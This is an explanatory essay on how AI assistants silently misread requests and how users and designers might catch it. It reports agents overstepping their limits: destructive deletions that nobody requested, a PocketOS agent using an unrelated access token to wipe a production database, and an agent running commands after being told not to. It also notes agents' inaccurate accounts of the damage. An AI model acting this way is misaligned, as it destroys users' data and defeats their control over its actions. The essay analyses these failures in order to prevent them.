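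Some misreadings remain easy to catch. A user who wanted a report on sales will notice from the title if it is about staff. But suppose she wanted a staff turnover figure that counted only resignations, and the report also counts retirements. It gives turnover as 14%, which looks as plausible as the 9% she would have got from resignations alone. A colleague would probably have asked about retirements while collecting the figures, but the report might explain its definition on page 8 or not at all.

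Written exchanges between people can have a similar weakness. According to *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, the site's users often start repairs but frequently leave them unfinished.

Users usually know what they meant, but they can catch a misreading only if the output shows which meaning the assistant chose, and a single percentage doesn't show that.

### Do wrong answers look different?

When the content of a response doesn't reveal the problem, the style may not either. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that people's mistakes often come with other signs of ignorance. Someone who gets calculus problems wrong is also likely to answer "I don't know" to some of them. They argue that a language model can be just as confident when it is completely wrong as when it is right. Their essay includes no measurements, but a later audit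 tested much the same idea.

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, examined the small language model that Apple lets developers build into apps, which has roughly 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device. The researchers collected 3,019 short answers for which the model rated its confidence at 80 or more out of 100; 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. For each answer they recorded 15 features that a user could see, such as its length, how easy it was to read, whether it contained hedging words and how confident the model claimed to be. They trained a classifier to predict from these features whether the answer was right.

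The classifier had an AUROC of 0.55, and a more complex one had an AUROC of 0.57. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Pandey and colleagues describe this as statistically equivalent to chance, meaning that the score is reliably below 0.60, the lowest value they thought could be useful. The likely range for the simpler classifier, 0.525 to 0.571, is entirely above 0.5, so the features probably contain a very faint signal, but it is too weak to help anyone decide which answers to check.

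They ran the same test on three other small models, and also asked all four models 110 questions that assumed something false:

| Model | AUROC from visible features | False-premise questions answered confidently |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 0.55 | 69.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.54 | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.59 | 12.7% |
| Ministral-3B | 0.64 | 7.3% |

The paper claims that the errors of Apple's model are harder to detect than the other models', but by its own figures Gemma's are slightly harder to detect. The other three models ran on a hosted service rather than on a device, which may also have affected the comparison.

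The result doesn't mean that users should trust the model, because only 28% of its confident answers to these questions were right. A user who distrusted all of them would usually have been right, but she could not have told from the style which ones to believe.

The audit also didn't test whether people notice misreadings. No human judges took part, and the questions mostly tested factual knowledge. The 15 features leave out the answer's meaning, which a user would compare with what she meant to ask. If she asked about sales, she could notice that the answer is about staff, whatever its readability score.

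### Asking the same question five times

Pandey and colleagues propose repeating the question and withholding the answer if the results disagree, as in the safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested. This check does not depend on how an answer looks. With five attempts per question, the share of 76 false-premise questions that received a confident answer fell from 75.0% to 2.6%.

On 103 ordinary factual questions, the check had a higher price. These counts follow from the published percentages:

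| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 44 | 24 |
| Wrong | 59 | 5 |
| Withheld | 0 | 74 |

The check prevented 54 wrong answers and lost 20 right ones. If a wrong answer is *c* times as bad as no answer, the harm is 59*c* without the check and 74 + 5*c* with it. The check is worthwhile when *c* is above about 1.4, which is well below RoomLine's ratio of 2.24. The check also makes the device do five times as much work, although an app could run it only on important questions.

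For misreadings, the check depends on how strongly the model favours one meaning. In the calendar example, with noon at 60% and 4 pm at 40%, five independent attempts would all agree only about 9% of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), so a check that requires all five to agree would usually catch the ambiguity. If the model gave noon 95%, all five would agree about 77% of the time, even when the user meant 4 pm, because repeating the request can't reveal a meaning the model almost never chooses. Agreement between runs didn't help with Mehta's coding agents either.

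### Why readable answers seem right

Readers judge whether an answer is right, but they can base those judgments on the wrong things. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to its answers.

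People overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they read the model's usual explanations. They were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the model's internal confidence was. Both problems shrank when the researchers reworded the explanations to match that confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

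So a model's internal probabilities can contain useful information about its accuracy that its usual prose doesn't convey. The confidence a model states is not always a good substitute for those probabilities. Apple's model rated its confidence at 98.8 out of 100 on average, and its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Apple does not give developers the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used.

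People may treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but not the hard-to-read ones.

The evidence is much stronger for repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) combined 51 studies in *The Truth About the Truth* and found that repeating a statement raised its truth ratings by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

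Replications have not supported a well-known experiment which suggested that a hard-to-read font makes people think more carefully about tricky math problems. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that the font had no effect on how many problems people solved. Making an assistant's prose harder to read is therefore unlikely to make users check it better.

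In all these experiments, people judged whether a statement or an answer was true, so the results don't show that polished prose makes people think an assistant understood their request. The manager could believe that turnover was 14% and still realise she had asked for something else. The more likely danger is that a well-written report gives her no reason to look up the definition on page 8.

Good prose is also now too common to distinguish one answer from another. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) built an automated judge for assistants that answer questions about meetings. Their calibration set included deliberately spoiled answers, but scores for relevance, fluency and coherence still clustered near the maximum, so they instead had the judge rate whether an answer was complete and faithful to the transcript. The judge needs the transcript to do this,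 and a user who missed the meeting may not have read it.

### What users say when a conversation goes wrong

Logs of real conversations give more direct evidence, though they record only what users typed. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people let researchers publish in return for free access to ChatGPT. The conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.

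Potts and Sudhof call a failure *invisible* if something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign of it. Of the 62,557 conversations with a failure, 79% had only invisible failures, 12% had only visible ones and 9% had both. In a *silent mismatch*, one type of invisible failure, the model pursues a different goal from the user's, but its response is plausible enough that neither side mentions the difference. This is very close to a silent misreading. It was among the three most common types, each more frequent than all visible failures together, so it appeared in more than 7.6% of all conversations, including those without a failure.

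To label the conversations, three language models first tagged each one with signals, such as a correction by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short summary of the tags, without the conversation itself, and decided whether there had been a failure and of what type. GPT-5.4 repeated this last step for 10,000 conversations and agreed with Opus about silent mismatches 89% of the time. When both models read the conversations directly, they agreed only 75% of the time. The shared summary partly explains the higher figure, so that figure is weak evidence that the labels are correct.

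The models agreed much less about some signals. They scored 0.20 for whether a response contained a silent assumption, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is understandable, because a labeller with only the text can't ask the user what she meant. The estimated frequency of silent mismatches is therefore rough.

"Invisible" here means invisible in the log. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, and some of these users may have spotted the mistake and closed the window or corrected the text themselves. Among conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures were invisible. Users may have noticed some of these too, since people don't always complain.

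Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The newer models failed much less often, which is encouraging, but the vast majority of their failures were still invisible. The test almost guaranteed this, because the people who wrote the requests never saw the new answers and so could not object to them.

### Which users objected

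Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, asked whether some users make failures visible more often than others. The fluency in the title is the user's skill in working with AI. They sampled about 1,000 English conversations a month from a larger version of WildChat, covering May 2023 to July 2025. They set aside two unusual groups, one based on a viral recipe for writing image prompts and one apparently from an automated chat agent, which left 20,969 conversations.

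Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's fluency in each conversation as minimal, low, moderate or high. It looked for behaviour such as refining a request over several messages, and counted passive acceptance of an answer against the user. The two extremes differed greatly:

| User's fluency | Conversations with a failure | Failures that were visible | Failures that were invisible | Conversations with an invisible failure |
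|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 24% | 12% | 86% | 21% |
| High | 64% | 59% | 22% | 14% |

(The remaining failures were mixed. The last column is the second multiplied by the fourth.)

Paradoxically, the most fluent users had far more failures. Potts and Sudhof's explanation is that these users attempted harder tasks and objected more readily. The last column suggests that fluent users were still better off in one respect, because a smaller share of their conversations contained a purely invisible failure.

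A problem with this comparison is that the rating describes one conversation, not a person's general ability. When a user objects to a bad answer, her objection makes the failure visible and also makes her look fluent. If she had got a good answer, she might have said nothing and received a low rating. Some of the pattern in the table could therefore arise even if all users were equally skilled.

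Fluency was still linked to visible failures after adjusting for conversation length, task difficulty and subject. With each step up in fluency, the odds that a failure was visible roughly doubled, but the odds of a conversation having no failure rose by only about 12%. These adjustments don't remove the overlap between the two labels. The study is good evidence that some users object much more than others, but weaker evidence that teaching people to be fluent would help them catch misreadings.

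### When users do notice

Users are most likely to notice a misreading when they can easily check the result. Visible failures in the larger study were most strongly associated with software development, probably because a programmer can run the code and paste the error message into her next message. Running the code helps more when it crashes than when it does the wrong task. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment also rarely accepted wrong answers to easy addition problems, which they could check in their heads.

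Users can also spot a misreading more easily when they have a clear goal. Someone who knows which Sam should receive the draft can check the recipient's name at a glance. But if she asks for "a good overview" of an unfamiliar subject, she may not have decided what it should cover, so she has little to compare the result with. She can then come to believe that she asked for what the assistant chose. Whether that counts as a misreading is debatable, since she may have had no definite meaning in mind.

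Knowing the subject should help users notice a misreading that has odd consequences. A personnel director who knows that few people resigned this year would find 14% suspicious, while a new manager might not. The conversation logs don't show how large this advantage is, because Potts and Sudhof measured users' skill with AI, not their knowledge of the subject. They also cite research in which expert users accepted AI responses uncritically.

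They recommend that designers encourage users to question and refine answers, and accept that this may make users less satisfied at the time. They did not test such a design, which would also have to direct users' attention to places where a misreading would show. A manager who asks for a shorter report and then a friendlier tone is refining it, but neither request would reveal that the report counts retirements among the leavers. She would be more likely to notice if she compared the report's number of leavers for a department she knows well with her own count.

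## What happens when an agent acts on a misreading?

A manager can check a wrong turnover figure before she uses it, but when an agent carries out a task itself, its mistakes take effect before she has anything to check.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete last quarter's draft invoices. She means the financial quarter, August to October, but the agent takes her to mean the calendar quarter, July to September. It deletes July's drafts, which she wanted to keep, and leaves October's. In a database query, the same misreading would produce a wrong total.

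The agent's next steps build on the mistake. It might renumber the remaining drafts to close the gap, and email the accountant that the quarter is finished. Both steps would be sensible if it had deleted the right months. Similarly, on a smaller scale, once the calendar assistant had written "noon", it was almost certain to confirm a noon meeting.

Some of these steps are harder to undo than others. The manager can restore July's drafts if a copy exists, but they may now share numbers with other invoices. She can't unsend the email. So whether she can reverse the damage depends partly on which copies were out of the agent's reach and on what other people have done in the meantime.

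### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, on a Windows computer. According to a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, he asked it to rename its current folder and move the files inside to "anuraag_xyz project". The agent ran one command to create that folder and another to move the files there.

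The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* summarises Gupta's report. After the first command failed, the agent allegedly continued as if the folder existed, and the moves overwrote all but one of the files. Attempts to reverse the changes reportedly failed too. Gupta had set up a separate folder for his experiments, which presumably limited the loss.

The missed signal was probably the result of the first command. One commenter pointed out that a program normally checks whether a command succeeded by reading its *exit status*, which is zero for success. The agent couldn't easily have looked for the folder instead, because it was supposed to be outside the only part of the disk the agent was allowed to search.

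Gupta thought the files had overwritten each other because of how Windows handles a missing destination. If someone moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist, Windows can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file. With three files called A, B and C, A would become "anuraag_xyz project", B would replace it, and C would replace B, leaving only the contents of C.

Commenters disputed this. One said Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name and reports an error. Another said the command would have created the folder. A third noticed that the agent's later file listing showed no surviving file with the new name. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows tool worked and had used AI to help analyse the incident. His report is reasonable evidence that the files disappeared, but the cause remains uncertain.

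The commenters' experiments show how easily such a mistake can become loud or silent. When one of them added a backslash to the end of the destination, Windows treated the destination as a folder and stopped with an error because that folder didn't exist. On Linux, the equivalent command did not move three files to a missing folder, but it renamed a single file without warning.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

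PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the *staging* environment, a version of the system used for testing changes.

Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this account of what happened:

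1. The agent found that a login credential did not match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.
3. It searched for an access token (a key that lets a program use a service) and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held the *production* database, the one that customers were using.

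The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not prompt for confirmation. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. According to its later explanation, it had assumed that the volume belonged only to staging and had not checked whether the volume's ID was shared with production.

The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. The next morning, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Because the backup was old, some recent customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

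*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for the provider, Railway, says that the company later recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* also reports the recovery. The data came back too late to help the people who had arrived to collect their cars that Saturday.

Crane says Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so the command deleted them too. Abdelwahab says the command made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disasters. Evidently Railway could undo the deletion, although Crane could not.

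Before the incident, customers could undo a volume deletion within 48 hours if they made it through Railway's website, but not if a program sent the same command. A Railway employee explains this in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) to another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, and calls deletions by programs immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to those deletions.

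Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane created it to manage web addresses, and he says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes and offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed and this one had the widest access possible, but concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious. Each has a reason to stress the other's mistakes, but they agree that the token could do far more than Crane needed.

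### Eleven repairs and 614 junctions

The only evidence for the third case is a Reddit post that has since been deleted. In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make 11 repairs to software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told it to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone.

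Ten repairs went smoothly. For the last repair, the agent had to replace an old test copy of the software with a new one. The old copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 *junctions*. In Windows, a junction looks like an ordinary folder but points to another folder, and these pointed to the developer's live files.

According to *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, the agent wrote a script to delete the old copy that went through it folder by folder, deleting the files in each one and in any folders inside. The agent had included a check to stop the script from following symbolic links, which are another kind of pointer, but the check did not apply to junctions. The script followed the junctions and deleted the live files too.

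The agent deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, or about 540 files a second. It was supposed to delete 7,332 of them, and the other 48,218 were live files. In the story about DWIM, the programmer stopped the deletion after about half a dozen files. At the agent's average speed, he would have had about a hundredth of a second to do that.

The script also deleted the old versions of the project's files, which the program Git had saved in a hidden folder on the same computer. An index of 7,221 file names survived, but Git could not use it to recover the contents. Commenters suggested file-recovery software and criticised the developer for not keeping a copy on a remote server. It is unclear whether he got any of the files back.

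The number of deleted files could have served as a warning. At a steady speed, the script would have deleted its 7,332nd file after about 14 seconds. If it had stopped there, at least 40,886 of the live files would have survived, even if every file it had deleted by then was live.

*Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* is a similar report about another company's agent. In it, a user says OpenAI's Codex deleted about 240 GB from his downloads folder, along with other files. He had redirected several standard Windows folders from one drive to another and asked Codex to move some source code between the same two drives. Nobody appears to have verified his account, but redirected folders may be a recurring problem for agents.

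### William Baude's lecture notes

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described the fourth case on X in November 2026, with a screenshot. His posts are the only first-hand account. He had asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of constitutional law notes, then gone to lunch.

NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reproduces the message Claude had left for the professor when he returned. Claude wrote that it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for autumn 2026 and a set of class notes from 2023, and had not restored them. It had found one wrong page reference, 485 instead of 484, but had not edited the notes to correct it. The task gave Claude no reason to delete the files.

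The message also asked whether Baude could restore the files from Dropbox, where he kept them. He restored them all. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes his post as a warning about using AI for mundane tasks. Baude called it a "useful public service announcement", according to NDTV.

It is not clear why the agent deleted anything. Baude said he had only told Claude to update the page numbers in old class notes, according to ITHome's Chinese report *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记*. The agent may have made temporary copies of the files and deleted too much when it removed them, as in the junctions case, but that is a guess.

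### What caused the four losses

An agent can misread a request, understand it but be wrong about the *environment* (the files, folders and services it works with), or disregard an instruction. Excessive permissions let a mistake do more damage, though they don't cause one by themselves.

| Case | Misread request | Misread environment | Excessive permissions | Instruction disregarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
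| Gemini CLI | No sign of it | Probably, about the folder | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| PocketOS | Possibly | Yes, by the agent's account | Yes | Arguably |
| Junctions | No | Yes | Yes, for work on copies | Broken by accident |
| Baude's notes | Unlikely | Unknown | Probably, for checking page numbers | Unknown |

None of the four is a clear case of a misread request. The junctions case is the easiest to classify because the developer's instruction was clear, and the agent's check for symbolic links suggests that the script was meant to follow it. Clearer wording would not have helped, and neither would a question such as "May I delete the old test copy?", because the developer would have said yes.

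The agent would probably not have deleted the PocketOS database if it had asked Crane first, since Crane did not want it to delete any volume. Abdelwahab says the agent's interpretation of its task drifted until deletion seemed reasonable. On that view, the agent partly misread the request by treating permission to do a routine task as permission to remove whatever was in the way.

That agent may also have disregarded an instruction, depending on how one reads its rules. The rule it quoted afterwards prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a Git command, so the agent did not literally break the rule, although a sensible programmer would have seen that the same reasoning applied. Crane describes a clearer example from December 2025, when a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction,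 then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly blamed a critical bug in the feature meant to restrict the agent.

Some smaller losses look more like misread requests. One commenter on frontpage asked Claude to remove a single function from a file, and it deleted the whole file. Another gave it a list of tasks, some already ticked off. Claude started on a finished one and deleted the existing files to make room for new ones. Both anecdotes are unverified, and in the first, Claude may have understood the request but taken a careless shortcut.

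### What an agent's apology can show

All four agents admitted fault. Gemini CLI referred to its "gross incompetence", and Claude told Baude that it had deleted his files "through my own carelessness". Crane published the PocketOS agent's explanation as a confession and described it as the agent "on the record".

An apology like this may say what the agent did, such as which files it deleted, and a person can check that against the files and the log of commands. It may also say why the agent did it, but a language model usually writes that part by reading the same log and producing a plausible explanation, so it is weak evidence of what caused the original command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* warns readers to treat some details of that case with caution because they came from the chatbot itself.

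The Hacker News commenters disagreed about whether such explanations have any value. One thought that a model simply plays the role of a person answering the question. Another replied that the log can be very long, and that a model can read it and suggest what went wrong much faster than the user can. A third proposed writing a fake log and asking the model why it took the actions recorded there. He expected the model to give reasons for actions it had never taken.

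The second commenter's use seems reasonable if the user treats the explanation as a lead to investigate, but she could mistake it for a diagnosis and fix the wrong thing. One user said he regularly asked Claude why it had made a mistake, then had it add a rule to its standing instructions. He found that Claude became more unpredictable as it added more of these rules.

An agent's apology can also be wrong about the damage. The PocketOS agent called deleting a volume irreversible, but Railway recovered the data. Gemini CLI said that the files had gone to "an unknown location" and that the loss was irreversible. It could not have known whether the files were recoverable, because it could not search the places where they might have been.

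By contrast, Claude's first message to Baude was useful because it named the files that were still missing and suggested where to find copies. The later remark about carelessness contained nothing that would help him prevent another loss.

### When the warning comes too late

These failures were silent when a warning could still have prevented the loss, even though the agents later reported their mistakes. A loud failure alerts someone before anyone relies on the result, but a deletion takes effect as soon as the agent runs the command. The developer with the junctions had already lost his files when the message reached him.

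A late warning is still much better than none. Crane contacted Railway publicly within ten minutes of the deletion. If he had found out a month later, the rental firms would have had more bookings to reconstruct, and Railway might no longer have had the data. Baude could have opened his syllabus months later and not known what had happened to it.

A warning needs to arrive while the user can still undo the action. Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours, so a customer who notices one within that time can reverse it but may not be able to afterward. If an agent emails the wrong Sam, the user can't undo it once Sam has read the message.

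Abdelwahab claims that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse, whereas a person stops and asks for help. For example, a commenter on frontpage described how GitHub Copilot damaged a file, deleted it and said it would rewrite it from memory, but no longer had enough of the original text to do so. In the junctions case and Baude's, however, the agent told the user what it had done. Another commenter quoted a log in which Claude deleted a file by mistake, noticed at once and restored it. It could restore the file only because the commenter had told it to save a version after every command.

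### How often does this happen?

Reported incidents don't show what usually happens when an agent acts on a misreading, because nobody knows how many similar tasks ended without a loss. People also share the worst and strangest cases. NDTV reported that Baude's post had more than two million views, but few people would have read a post about Claude correcting a page number.

A calculation with invented figures shows how little we can learn from the incidents. If 100,000 people each gave an agent ten tasks a day, 250 days a year, they would assign 250 million tasks a year.

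| Chance of a serious loss per task | Losses a year among all users | One user's chance of a loss in a year | Chance that a test of 250 tasks shows none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 25,000 | 22% | 97.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 250 | 0.25% | 99.98% |

Either rate would produce many news stories, although the first is a hundred times higher. A test of 250 tasks would probably find no losses at either rate. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need to run about 30,000 typical tasks without a loss.

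Testers can learn more from fewer runs by creating situations that invite a harmful action. The overall rate is then the product of two numbers:

P(loss) = P(risky situation) × P(loss | risky situation)

If 1 task in 1,000 involves a risky situation and the agent causes a loss in 10% of those, it causes a loss in 1 task in 10,000 overall. A test of this kind estimates only the 10% figure. How often risky situations arise depends on what users ask for and what they give the agent access to, so losses could rise even as agents become more careful.

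The experiments with already-fixed bugs and outdated instruction files estimated something like the second number, but for unnecessary code changes, which are usually much less serious than deleting a database. In both experiments, the rate changed sharply with the wording of the instructions, so a user can't learn from either how likely an agent is to delete her files.

A test also has to cover the agent that causes the damage and the route its command takes. When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it should not have been possible and that "We have evals for this" (evals are tests of how a system behaves). Abdelwahab describes continuous tests of Railway's own agent, which holds destructive changes for the user to review. If the chief executive meant those tests, they would not have measured this risk, because Crane was using Cursor's agent, which sent its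 command directly to Railway.

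## Can a model signal that it may have misread a request?

A warning after a deletion may come too late, so an agent should ideally signal doubt before it acts. But if it asks before almost every step, answering could take the user as much effort as doing the job herself, so the agent has to choose when to ask.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose there is a probability *p* that an assistant has misread a request. Acting on the misreading would do harm *H*, and a question would cost the user *q*, measured in the same units. If her answer always settles the matter, the assistant should ask when

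*p* × *H* > *q*

or *p* > *q*/*H*. With a harm of 50 and a question costing 1, it should ask whenever the risk is above 2%.

If a misreading does 50 units of harm and a question does 1, an agent that believes its risk of misreading is 1% expects to do 0.5 units of harm by acting, so it acts. If its true risk is 10%, the expected harm is 5 units and it should have asked. The agent applied the rule correctly, but its estimate was wrong. Over 100 such requests, it would misread about ten and do 500 units of harm, while asking every time would have done 100.

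This rule is much older than language models. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), the engineer C. K. Chow showed that a machine that recognises printed characters should reject a character when the probability of its best guess falls below a threshold, which depends on how harmful errors and rejections are. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied similar reasoning to office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut estimated from an email how likely it was that the user wanted help scheduling a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was low, acted if it was high, and asked the user if it was in between.

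In the calendar example, a model that gives noon a probability of 60% has a 40% risk of being wrong if it chooses noon. If that estimate is right, asking the user is worthwhile when a wrong time is more than 2.5 times as bad as being asked. Most people would probably say a wrong time is that bad if anyone else is coming to the meeting.

However, the models that Sullutrone and colleagues tested often wrote the wrong database query even after the user had helpfully answered a clarifying question. If a question prevents only a share *s* of misreadings, the rule becomes *p* × *H* × *s* > *q*. When *s* is one half, the 2% threshold rises to 4%.

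The harm also depends on whether the user will notice a wrong guess, so a model can make one much less harmful by stating its assumption. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published guidance on how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks about popular colleges in Rochester. It recommends answering for Rochester, New York, and offering to help if the user meant a different Rochester. Someone who meant the one in Minnesota loses a few seconds, because the answer names the state.

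### Do models ask when they should?

*MIST* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask about ambiguous voice commands in simulated smart homes. Each model received a spoken request and a written description of the home, the current state of every device and the conversation so far. The researchers used software to generate 10,000 conversations with varied accents, background noise and repeated words. Some requests fitted more than one device, such as a command for the bedroom light in a home with two bedrooms. The researchers instructed the models to ask about any ambiguous command and "Never guess".

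Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, failed to ask a question about 93.3% of the ambiguous requests, compared with 10.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models had the same instructions, so telling a model not to guess is evidently not enough if it can't recognise that it is guessing.

Flash-Lite also missed 94.0% of redundant requests, such as a command to turn on a light that was already on. It left the home in the correct state on 57.3% of turns, compared with 79.5% for Pro. A program that ignored every request would have scored 71.6%, because many requests in the test should not have changed anything.

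Pro's 10.6% miss rate makes its results look better than they are. It failed to respond as expected in 73.0% of cases where it should have confirmed a valid request. If many of those failures were needless questions, Pro caught ambiguous requests partly by asking too readily. When the user asked for something that didn't exist, all the Gemini models failed to point this out more than 70% of the time. People who checked 300 of the examples judged about 8% of the expected responses to be wrong, so some of Pro's misses may be due to faulty labels.

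The ambiguities in this test were unusually easy to detect. A conventional program with the same list of devices could count the matching lights, much as SHRDLU could find three pyramids when the user asked for "the pyramid". No list of devices or meetings would show that "forward two hours" has two meanings. In ordinary conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably miss more than 10.6% of ambiguities, though newer models may do better on both kinds of request.

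Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also provides evidence from real use, based on about 500,000 interactive sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the results, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

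Anthropic also used Claude to classify why each side stopped the work. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or supply missing technical details | 32% |
| To run tests or collect other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
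| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were clearly about what the user meant. If the same share applied on the most complex tasks, Claude asked about a vague request in roughly 2% of turns on those tasks. Some choices between approaches may also have resolved ambiguities, and some users were probably correcting misreadings that Claude had not noticed.

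Asking more questions about harder tasks makes sense if an agent is more likely to misunderstand them. But the number of questions doesn't show whether they were the right ones, or how often Claude misread a request and nobody stopped it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing any code, may affect the figures.

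### Using confidence to decide

An assistant needs an estimate of *p* to apply the rule. A developer can get one by having the model state its confidence as a number, or by running the same request several times and measuring how often the results agree.

A model's stated confidence is useful only if it is accurate near the top of the scale. Apple's on-device model gave an average confidence of 98.8 out of 100, which implies a 1.2% risk of error. With a threshold of 2%, the model would go ahead under the rule, although most of its confident answers were wrong. Those were mostly factual errors, but an equally poor estimate of the risk of misreading would make the rule fail in the same way. Even a much smaller error in the estimate matters, because 99% and 90% both sound high but fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

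Repeated runs don't depend on the model's self-assessment, and they can quickly detect an ambiguity when the model chooses each of two readings about equally often. They are less practical when one reading is unlikely but important to catch. If a model chooses the second reading 10% of the time, it takes 29 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. If the model chooses it 2% of the time, it takes 149 runs, and asking the user would usually be more practical.

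The assistant can also express its doubt in words. OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty in ordinary phrases by default, such as "If I understand what you mean", rather than in percentages. With a phrase like that, the model admits it may have misread the request but doesn't give the user anything to check. Stating the interpretation, as in "I counted retirements as departures", is more useful, even if the model is sure it was right to count them.

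### Reading back a plan

A read-back can reveal a misreading when the model has no doubts at all. OpenAI illustrates this with a user who asks an assistant to book a business trip to London for March 15–18, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before it books anything, the assistant presents a plan and asks for corrections:

- The flights will arrive in London on March 15 and return on March 18.
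- They will be non-stop if possible.
- The hotel stay will be three nights.
- The total budget will be $4,000.
- The assistant will complete all the bookings within 24 hours.

The user never mentioned a budget or non-stop flights, so the plan shows her two assumptions she can reject. It also resolves an ambiguity she may not have noticed. Flights from San Francisco to London usually land the next day, so a trip that starts on March 15 could mean leaving or arriving on that date. But she can correct only what the plan states, and it doesn't mention, for example, whether the tickets will be refundable.

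A single read-back can replace many questions. Suppose an agent makes 50 small choices while preparing a report, each with a 1% chance of being wrong and a harm of 50 if it is. No single choice justifies a question costing 1. If the choices are independent, however, there is a 39% chance that at least one is wrong. The table compares the options if reading a summary of all 50 costs the user 5:

| Approach | Cost to the user | Expected harm | Total |
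|---|---|---|---|
| Make every choice without asking | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Ask 50 questions | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| One read-back, she catches half the mistakes | 5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| One read-back, she catches a tenth | 5 | 22.5 | 27.5 |

In this invented case, the read-back is worthwhile if she catches more than a fifth of the mistakes. She is less likely to do so if the plan is long, so a good plan would start with the assumptions that matter most and are least certain.

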